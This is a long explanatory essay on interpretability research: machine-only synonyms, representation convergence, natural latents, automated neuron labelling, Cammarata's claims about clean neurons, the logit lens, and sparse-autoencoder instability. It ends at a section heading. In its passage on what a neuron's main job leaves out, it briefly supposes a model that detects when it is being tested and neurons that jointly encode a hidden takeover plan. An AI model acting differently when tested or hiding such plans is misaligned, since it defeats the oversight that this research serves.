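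The researchers also asked Gemma what its new words meant. It had never seen definitions of them, but it described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested such descriptions by replacing the new word in the prompt with its description and measuring whether Gemma behaved the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, scored 83% on average.

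A high score doesn't make the description correct, though. The compiled description of the word for wrong answers scored 127%, so it made the answers even worse than the training examples. Its instructions included replying with a random word or a random string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but a reader wouldn't learn from the description that the word simply means "incorrect".

Single-word synonyms gave the strangest results. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, the model's suggestions included "lack". They asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never been exposed to the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and Tafjord's team call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models consistently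 but seem to people to be unrelated in meaning.

| What the new word was for | Word it started from | A synonym the model gave | Score of the synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | accurate | statement | 86% |
| Short answers | accurate | precise | 48% |
| Refusals | single | nonfunctional | 44% |
| Flattery | single | unrivaled | 25% |
| Wrong answers | single | tiny | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary | 2% |

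Some of these synonyms may be left over from the starting word. "Solitary" is close to "single" and "precise" is close to "accurate", and neither has much to do with the new word's purpose. This could explain why the model listed them, but not why "unrivaled" makes it flatter people or why "lack" makes it brief. At least in some prompts, models respond to ordinary English words in ways a reader wouldn't expect. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, an interview by Yascha Mounk, the computer scientist David Bau raises a similar worry that when models write out their reasoning before they answer, they may use English words in a sense of their own.

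Most of the experiment doesn't test whether networks have concepts that people lack, because the researchers themselves chose the concepts, such as flattery and brevity. One exception is a trained word for answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. This property has an exact definition but no everyday name, and a person can't tell from the definition what such answers are like. Gemma produced them 67% of the time with the trained word, and 28% of the time when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. The researchers could use the word to control the property, but they didn't learn from it how to recognise the property.

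### Whether networks converge on the same concepts

If all capable systems arrive at the same concepts, people may already have words for most of them. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They reason that pictures and texts both come from the same world, so a network that models either one well has to model that world.

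One way to compare two networks is to take a picture of a wolf, list the pictures that each network treats as most similar to it, and count how many appear on both lists. Repeating this for many pictures gives an overall score. The same method can compare an image network with a language model if every picture has a caption.

Researchers disagree about what later results show. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), this challenge suggests that part of the similarity may come from chance correlations, which can arise more easily as networks grow.

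*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that more capable networks increasingly represent the same relations between concepts, such as a wolf being more like a dog than like a lorry. The trend weakens when the test also requires the networks to match on how much more alike the wolf and the dog are.

Even strong convergence among networks wouldn't show that their shared concepts are human ones. The word "lack" shortened answers from both Gemma and Gemini, so two models can share a usage that people don't have, though both come from Google and may have similar training data. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also expect the gap between people and machines to widen once machines outperform people, because such machines can do things we don't yet know how to do. This is plausible for AlphaZero, but a machine can also outperform people by searching faster or using familiar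 concepts more carefully.

### When a concept must be translatable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be certain that its concept will translate into another agent's concepts, whatever those are. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

Suppose Alice and Bob each see two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle. The bicycle is red, orange or blue all over, and each patch may or may not have a scratch, independently of everything else. Alice's concept is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

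- Redundancy: she can work out its value from either patch alone.
- Mediation: once she knows its value, seeing one patch gives her no further information about the other.

| Possible concept | Redundancy | Mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the colour is warm or cool | yes | no |
| The exact colour | yes | yes |
| The exact colour, and whether the first patch has a scratch | no | yes |

Only the bicycle's exact colour satisfies both mediation and redundancy. "Warm" fails mediation because a warm bicycle may be red or orange, so seeing one red patch still reveals that the other is red. A concept that includes a scratch on the first patch fails redundancy because the second patch contains no information about the scratch.

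Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the patches, and that Bob's concept also meets the mediation condition. They prove that Bob's concept must determine Alice's if hers is a natural latent. Everything the two patches have in common, including their colour, must be part of Bob's concept, because otherwise one patch would still give him information about the other. If Bob uses the last concept in the table, he can translate it into Alice's by ignoring the scratch.

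They also prove that no other concept comes with this guarantee. Bob could use either the entire first patch or the entire second patch as his concept, since both meet the mediation condition. Alice's concept is translatable in both cases only if he can work it out from either patch alone, which is the redundancy condition. If the conditions hold only approximately, both results still hold approximately.

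Real networks probably don't meet these conditions in the cases that matter most here. AlphaZero and a grandmaster often disagree about which continuation is best, and the guarantee doesn't apply where their predictions differ. Natural latents also don't always exist. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and its caption may each identify the bridge, but they can share other information too. If the photograph shows fog, the caption is more likely to mention fog, so "Golden Gate Bridge" fails the mediation condition.

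To apply the theorem to a trained network, someone would also have to decide which activations count as the latent variable and how to divide up what the network observes. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The translation could be as complicated as the maps that made untrained networks appear to run an algorithm, which would make it of little use to someone who wants a short statement of what a unit means.

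### Comparing human and machine concepts directly

The most direct evidence comes from giving people and networks the same objects to compare. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024; journal version 2025), Florian Mahner and colleagues looked for the dimensions that explain which images people and image networks treat as similar. For example, asked to pick the odd one out of an orange, a basketball and a banana, someone who goes by what the objects are will pick the basketball, while someone who goes by shape and colour will pick the banana.

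People relied mostly on dimensions of meaning, such as whether something is food, while the networks relied mostly on visual ones. Many of the networks' dimensions were interpretable and looked similar to human dimensions, but closer comparison showed that they only approximated the human ones and were less consistent about which objects they covered. These findings support Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's warning about concepts that seem to be shared. They give less support to the idea that people lack words for machine concepts, because "round" and "orange" are ordinary words. The networks differed from people mainly in how much weight they gave to properties that people can already name.

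Image networks may also be a poor guide to models that learn from text. Changde Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models, including some that also process images, represent objects along dimensions that are largely interpretable and resemble human ones. Any such comparison also needs a human baseline, since people differ in what they mean by common nouns. If a model's concept of a finch differs from one person's no more than another person's does, it isn't alien.

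Repeating Mahner and colleagues' comparison on increasingly capable models would test the two predictions. The gap between models and people should keep shrinking if convergence extends to human concepts, but it should start to grow in areas where the models outperform people if Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim are right.

Researchers could test whether human vocabulary lacks words for a machine concept by repeating the chess experiment with more players, split into three groups. One group would study examples of the concept, another would read the best description experts could write in existing chess terms, and the third would study unrelated AlphaZero positions. If the description helped as much as the examples, the existing vocabulary would be enough. If the examples helped no more than the unrelated positions, the improvement in the original experiment probably came from general practice. If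 the vocabulary view is right, the examples should help most, and players who had learned the concept should then be able to name it and use the name to explain new positions to one another.

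## The view that plain language is enough

Many researchers who label a model's units assume that they can describe each one in ordinary words if they look closely enough. If a unit seems to have no human name, they suspect that nobody has found the right description yet. For years the evidence was against them, because automated methods found good descriptions for only a tiny share of the neurons in a language model. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to produce that evidence, argued that researchers had misread it. He is probably right that many neurons have a recognisable theme, but his figures are preliminary, and someone can know a neuron's theme without fully knowing what the neuron means.

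### Describing neurons automatically

A person can interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most and guessing what they have in common, but this takes too long for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to another model, OpenAI's GPT-4. They used it on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, in three steps:

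1. GPT-4 receives texts along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then receives the description and new texts without activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token.
3. A program scores the description by how well the predictions match the real activations.

The score is a correlation. If pᵢ is the predicted activation for token i, aᵢ is the real one, and p̄ and ā are their averages, the score is

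Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means that the description is no help. In this made-up example, "dogs" is a good description of the neuron and "adverbs" is a bad one:

| | the | dog | barked | loudly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | |
| Prediction from "dogs" | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.95 |
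| Prediction from "adverbs" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −0.52 |

Most of the project's neuron descriptions did badly. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that only about 1.7% of the neurons, roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and that most of the neurons they described weren't very interesting.

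The 1.7% depends on GPT-4 as well as GPT-2 XL. A neuron can score badly because it has no short description, because GPT-4 failed to find one, or because GPT-4 misapplied a good one when making its predictions. Results from 2023 suggested that GPT-4 was part of the problem. Its descriptions were worse than human-written ones, and scores rose when the researchers had it think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions. More capable models also wrote better descriptions.

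The format of the descriptions may also have been a problem. A sample description in InfoQ (2023) begins with "the main thing", which implies that the neuron has one. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread, and argues that it is hard to capture them with a description written in a single pass.

Leo Gao, a member of the team, noticed that high-scoring descriptions were often too broad. For example, "animals" would score as well as "dogs" in the table, and the mistake would show up only in a text about cats. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts co-wrote, tested the same descriptions more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

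EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later estimated that its method could describe 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. It also found that models' descriptions resembled those people write. That is encouraging, but people can also get a description wrong, as happened with the field's most famous neuron.

### The cat-and-car neuron

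Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote, presented it as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, and the neuron became a standard example of polysemanticity.

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, describes how he looked at the neuron's images again for one thing they might all show and settled on a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics reports that he spotted this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

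Anyone can find a common thread in a set of pictures after the fact, so it matters that the new description also fits images the old one didn't mention. Several of the examples below come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*:

| Image | Is it a cat or a car? | Is it V-shaped? | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | yes | yes | yes |
| Front of a car, at an angle | yes | yes | yes |
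| Fox's face | no | yes | yes |
| Corner of a pool table | no | yes | yes |
| Nose of a bullet train | no | yes | yes |
| Snail's shell | no | no | no |

Round shapes lower the neuron's activation, which the description "cats and cars" does not suggest. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose or outline shared by different kinds of object, and that as far as he knows nobody had noticed them. When he gets stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it if he couldn't use groups of nouns.

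The old description was true, since the neuron does fire on cats and cars. The researchers who wrote it listed what they saw but wrongly inferred that the items had nothing in common. That inference stood for six years in one of the most closely studied networks, while the neuron and the evidence about it stayed the same. So experts' acceptance of a description, even for years, is weak evidence that it is the best one available.

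The same goes for "V shape". Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. This leaves it unclear how much of the neuron's behaviour the shape explains. If a plain drawn V activated the neuron as strongly as a cat's face does, the shape would be a full explanation. If the cat's face activated it much more strongly, the neuron would also be responding to something else about cats. The words are also a little vague. A reader told that the neuron detects pointed things might well expect it to fire for a dobermann's face, but it doesn't.

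A neuron's triggers may also seem unrelated because the reader lacks the concept that unites them. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds both when a physical system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. An observer decides that the neuron must be polysemantic, but it tracks entropy, which rises in both cases.

But a determined observer can find something in common among almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* invents a neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and then explains that Italy makes all of them. So do many other countries. To find out whether the neuron tracks Italy, a researcher would have to compare its responses to, for example, Italian and Spanish tiles. Cammarata's V interpretation has better support, because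 he can point to things without a V that don't activate the neuron.

### How a neuron acquires its meanings

Some mixed neurons have no single shape behind them. Cammarata thinks most of these come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron begins by detecting one pattern and takes on related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

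Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see that it responds to a pair of letters and to a phrase about home repairs, and could reasonably call it polysemantic. The middle step explains why it responds to both.

Some apparent mixtures turned out to be single concepts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali explained that part too. A researcher who couldn't read the Base64 or the Bengali would have counted three unrelated concepts.

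Cammarata presents recursive generalisation as a rival to superposition in explaining why a neuron responds to several things. If the cause is superposition, those things can be unrelated as long as they rarely occur together, and later layers need some way to tell them apart. If it is recursive generalisation, the things are related, and the network may gain by treating them alike.

Researchers could test which is right for a given neuron. Copies of the model saved during training would show whether "diy" came before "do it yourself". They could also change the neuron's activation in both contexts and see whether the output shifts the same way.

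Without tests like these, recursive generalisation is hard to refute, because each new meaning has to resemble only one of the earlier ones. You can get from savings banks to river banks, then to trout, and then to Schubert, who wrote the "Trout" Quintet, so a neuron that fired on both savings banks and Schubert would count as a success for the theory.

Some known neurons look like hard cases for this view. One in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which have no obvious connection. In Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo*, the causes Cammarata gives for the early trouble include model designs that kept the deeper layers from learning well, poor visualisation tools, and scoring methods that could rate a plausible but wrong explanation as correct. If he is right about the designs, some neurons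 in older models did respond to unrelated things, and his optimism applies mainly to newer models.

Even if every neuron had one meaning, the network could still hold concepts that no single neuron stands for. Suppose one neuron detects heat and another detects dogs. Both firing together might represent a hot dog, the food, which is not the meaning of either neuron. Finding that each neuron has one meaning would be evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron, but it wouldn't show that a list of neurons is a complete list of concepts.

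Still, there is good reason to look again at neurons in the parts of a network where a function such as ReLU acts on each one separately. Rotating the activations just before that step would change what the network computes, so the neurons' directions are special there, whereas in some other parts of the network any direction is as good as any other.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's essay made news mostly for its estimates of how many neurons have one main meaning. With the help of current AI tools, he examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

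A pole is the positive or the negative end of a neuron's activity. In many recent language models a neuron can be strongly active in either direction, and the two directions can have different effects.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | roughly 90% |
| Unit counted | neuron | neuron | neuron pole |
| How many | all 307,200 | random sample of 500 | preliminary audit |
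| Standard | description scores well at predicting activations | one main meaning | one main job, often with small related offshoots |

Mowshowitz warns against reading these figures as a rise in interpretability from 1.7% to 90%, and that reading would be wrong because the last column describes a different model and a different unit. If a neuron fires on French when positive and on football when negative, the two topics are unrelated, but both poles would count as clean because each fires on only one topic. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent of each other, both would be clean in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still fire on two unrelated topics.

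The two figures for GPT-2 XL cover the same neurons but use different standards. In 2023 a description had to predict a neuron's activations token by token, including how strong they were. "One main meaning" is a looser standard. A neuron that responds mainly to "pr" can meet it even if the label predicts its weaker activations badly. Sampling error isn't a serious problem, since with 500 neurons it is only about 4 percentage points each way.

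A fair comparison would be easy to set up. Cammarata could score his new descriptions of the 500 neurons with the 2023 method, or someone could judge the 2023 descriptions by his new standard. The first test would show how much of the improvement comes from better descriptions, and the second would show how much comes from a more lenient test.

There are other reasons to treat the figures with care. The percentages depend on where Cammarata set his thresholds. Nobody has peer-reviewed them, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but has left the details to a companion paper. That paper had not been published when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* covered the dispute. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also has a financial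 interest in the answer.

### What a main job leaves out

Several people at OpenAI called the essay historic, while many interpretability researchers thought it was fine. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about words. Cammarata would count a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with grouped meanings, because the network probably treats them as similar. He also says that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer. Nanda could accept this and still want to know what the neuron does outside its main job.

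Those cases matter to someone deciding whether to trust a model. Suppose 98% of a neuron's activations are responses to complaints about late deliveries, and the rest are responses to signs that someone is testing the model. "Late deliveries" is a fair summary, but a safety researcher would care about the 2% it leaves out.

Nanda's deeper worry is that people who understand part of what a neuron does will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is far-fetched, but the reasoning is sound, because correct labels for both neurons wouldn't reveal the plan. According to HeadTopics, Nanda also argues that a full understanding has to explain how individual neurons connect into circuits.

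Cammarata answers that understanding one part of a network makes the others easier to understand, just as each piece placed in a jigsaw puzzle limits where the others can go. He thinks larger models help because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part you care about. He expects studying the whole network to work better than searching directly for something as fuzzy as deception, which is probably made of smaller parts that matter for safety. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what the field needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

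The cat-and-car neuron is a problem for the jigsaw argument. Researchers had labelled many of the neurons around it, but for six years those labels didn't expose the mistake. Perhaps too few neurons had been labelled. A slightly wrong label may also fit its neighbours almost as well as the right one, in which case errors could spread along with correct interpretations.

Cammarata's view of neurons also makes a short label harder to write. He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as a car or a curve. He now thinks that what a neuron does to the information passing through it matters more than what it detects, and that its job is often to switch a region of the network on or off. OpenAI's summary of the 2023 project gives a simple example. A neuron that fires on full stops could be making the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The label "full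 stops" fits both. So on Cammarata's own account, we need to know what a neuron does as well as what activates it.

Ordinary language could still express the other half, as in "fires on full stops and makes a capital letter more likely". It can also describe Cammarata's stranger examples, such as a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. No single word names that feeling, but most people will recognise it. This is some evidence against the idea that machine concepts need new words. At least some concepts that look alien may be familiar ones that nobody has named.

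### Reading words from activations

All these descriptions come from an outside observer who puts a unit's behaviour into words. Another approach is to read words directly from the activations, which could show what a model is representing when its answer doesn't. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. The reply contained only the five numbers, so the researchers had to look inside the model's layers to see whether the second instruction had any effect.

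The simplest tool for this is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model uses a calculation at its last layer to score possible next words, and the logit lens applies that same calculation to activations from an earlier layer. Suppose the model's list of numbers for "spider" is (2, 1) and its list for "ant" is (1, 2). If the activations at a middle layer are (3, 1), "spider" scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and "ant" scores 5, so the lens outputs "spider".

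In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on verbalizable representations, which also uses a lens to read words from activations. One of its experiments swaps "spider" for "ant". If a model is asked how many legs the creature that spins webs has, a lens might read "spider" partway through, even though the question doesn't name the animal. Changing the activations from (3, 1) to (1, 3) makes the lens read "ant" instead. If the model then answers six rather than eight, "spider" named something the model was using to work out its answer. If it still answers eight, "spider" may have been a by-product.

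A successful swap is better evidence than a matching description, because it tests what the internal state does. But a lens of this kind is limited to its vocabulary, which has no single word for the righteousness of a bargain hunter. It might also produce "cats", "dogs" and "chase" for a sentence without showing which animal is chasing the other.

A lens also gives a word when the activations hold nothing that a person would put into words, such as the model's place in a list, because some word always gets the highest score. If the activations were (0.1, 0.05), the lens would still give "spider", with a score of 0.25 against 0.2 for "ant". Even a word that the model does use may have a different meaning in the model than it has for us. In Gemma, for example, "lack" made the answers shorter.

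## Whether a network has one correct set of concepts

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. One researcher lists six concepts: red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. Another lists nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Both lists account for everything the network represents, and every entry is easy to understand. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to ask whether either list is the right one.

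The answer matters to most of the views about meaning. People who think plain language is enough and people who want to coin new words both assume that a network has definite units to describe. A mathematical definition of meaning has to pick out those units. But if the network's internals don't determine which units are the right ones, "blue square" could describe its unit perfectly without being one of the network's concepts, and no list of meanings would be the one correct list.

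Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a long list of features from a model's activations. They clearly don't all find the same list, but it is harder to say whether the differences come from the autoencoders or from the model.

### The same network, a different list

An autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activations from the small model Pythia 160M. They used the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

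To compare the lists, they paired each feature in one with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activations. A feature counted as shared if both directions led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

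Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at picking out the texts that activate it. The feature paired with it in the other list had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder could have missed the citation feature.

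The percentages also depend on the autoencoder's settings. Longer training raised the overlap and longer lists lowered it. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used shorter lists and an older autoencoder design, found that over 90% of features were shared. So the 30% figure doesn't measure how indeterminate Llama's concepts are.

Two lists can also differ in every entry and still describe the same part of the network. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No direction in one list has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none counts as shared, but both lists cover the same three-dimensional space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders can recover the same subspace even when the features don't reappear. In such cases the network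 seems to determine the space, and the autoencoder's seed helps determine how it is divided into features.

### Longer lists split and combine concepts

Anyone training an autoencoder must also choose how many features it can learn. Earlier researchers had noticed that a feature can split into several when the autoencoder is allowed to learn more. For example, a feature for Base64 became three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. If allowing more features only split existing ones, autoencoders of different sizes would differ only in their level of detail.

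Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then rebuilt the activations better. An improvement meant that the added feature held information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while a worse result meant that it duplicated something already there. The 1,536-feature autoencoder had 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

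Longer lists also combined concepts into single entries. The nine-entry list of coloured shapes needs one active feature for a blue square, while the six-entry list needs two. Because training rewards few active features, it can favour a single "blue square" feature even if the network represents blue and square separately.

To look for combinations, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It rewrote each direction as a sum of simpler ones, about four on average. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

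This is good evidence that many features have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those parts, because the sums accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest might be error or what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists.

### When a narrow feature takes over

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a problem that more detail doesn't explain. One feature of Gemma 2 2B fires on words that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fires instead.

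The model can still identify S as the first letter of "short". The researchers showed that this information came from the "short" feature, whose direction contained a small component of "starts with S". Switching the feature off made the model much less likely to give the right letter. After they had removed the S component from the feature, switching it off had little effect. They call this absorption because the narrow feature has absorbed part of the general one.

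The autoencoder's training objective explains why this happens. In a small artificial example, the researchers used a general feature present in 25% of inputs and a narrow one present in 5%, always together with the general one. If both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, a merged feature can represent the two together with strength √2, or about 1.41, instead of the total of 2 that separate features would need.

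| What is present | Share of inputs | Total strength with separate features | Total strength with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Both features | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly, but training penalises total strength, so absorption gets the better score. The autoencoder learned the absorbed version, although it had recovered all four features in the example when they occurred independently. The researchers also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

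The researchers wrote the list of concepts for the artificial example themselves, so a correct list existed, and the autoencoder failed to find it. Absorption is therefore evidence against the autoencoder, but it doesn't settle whether a language model has a correct list of concepts.

### Good descriptions of an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to rely on the quality of descriptions when choosing between rival lists of concepts. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the models with random weights.

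For each autoencoder, a Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 features. It then used each description to judge whether the highlighted words in a set of texts were the right ones. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings. The gap was wider for the smallest models, while the results overlapped for the largest.

A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still processes the same word in much the same way each time. A feature can therefore fire on "papers" or "trainers" even though the network has learned nothing about either. As a control, the researchers replaced a word's usual list of numbers with new random numbers each time the word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

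Another measure did reveal a difference. For each feature, the researchers calculated the entropy

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires only on "papers" and grows as the activation spreads over more words. In trained models it rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way.

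Autoencoders may well find concepts that trained models have learned, and Heap and colleagues don't deny it. But a high average score can't establish that they do, let alone show which of two well-described lists contains the concepts the network uses.

### Many algorithms in one small network

Rival interpretations also arise without autoencoders. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, as in the earlier example of the swapped digits.

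The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning subnetworks that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as OR or AND, by dividing its activations into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1. A neuron that simply adds the inputs shows how this can go two ways:

| Inputs | Activation | If 1 and above means "1" | If only 2 means "1" |
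|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | | OR | AND |

An interpretation of a whole circuit assigns gates that fit together from one layer to the next. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 across all circuits. The researchers also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched their steps. They found 159 perfect matches under the swapping test from causal abstraction, including at least one for each algorithm.

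Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so learning more tasks may rule out some interpretations. Language models learn many tasks, but nobody can search one exhaustively to find out how many interpretations remain.

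These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A network with redundant parts may really contain two circuits that can each do the whole job. The search also allowed only two-valued interpretations, so it couldn't describe the neuron in the table as "how many inputs are 1", which is a better description than either OR or AND. Even so, Méloux and colleagues show that more than one explanation can pass the field's usual tests, even with complete access to a tiny network.

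### When two interpretations count as the same

Some of these explanations might be the same one in different forms. In March 2026, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva proposed a way to decide this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such network, so they estimate equivalence by comparing two models and some variants of each. They make a variant by changing parts of a model that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether the model's activations are more similar to its own variant's than to the other model's, where "similar" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. After n rounds, the score is

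1 − |s/n − 1|

Each of the n rounds has two comparisons, one starting from each model, and s counts how often a model is closer to its own variant. If both models use the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If it always happens, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sorted the numbers and two counted them. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined sorting with counting averaged 0.01. The method therefore detected both identical and related algorithms without being given a description of them.

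This is useful because researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works the same way. But they still wouldn't know which interpretation of the small model is right. The two XOR algorithms both fit one network, but other networks may implement only one of them. If so, the algorithms are not equivalent under the definition, and they remain competing interpretations of the first network.

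Researchers using the method also need to know which parts of a model they can safely change. For language models, Sun and Toneva took this from circuits that other researchers had found, and the XOR network had 85 circuits to choose from. Their definition also depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and they argue that dropping this requirement leads to absurd results. So the proposal removes some duplicate interpretations, but someone still has to decide how detailed an interpretation should be.

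### Better tools and better units

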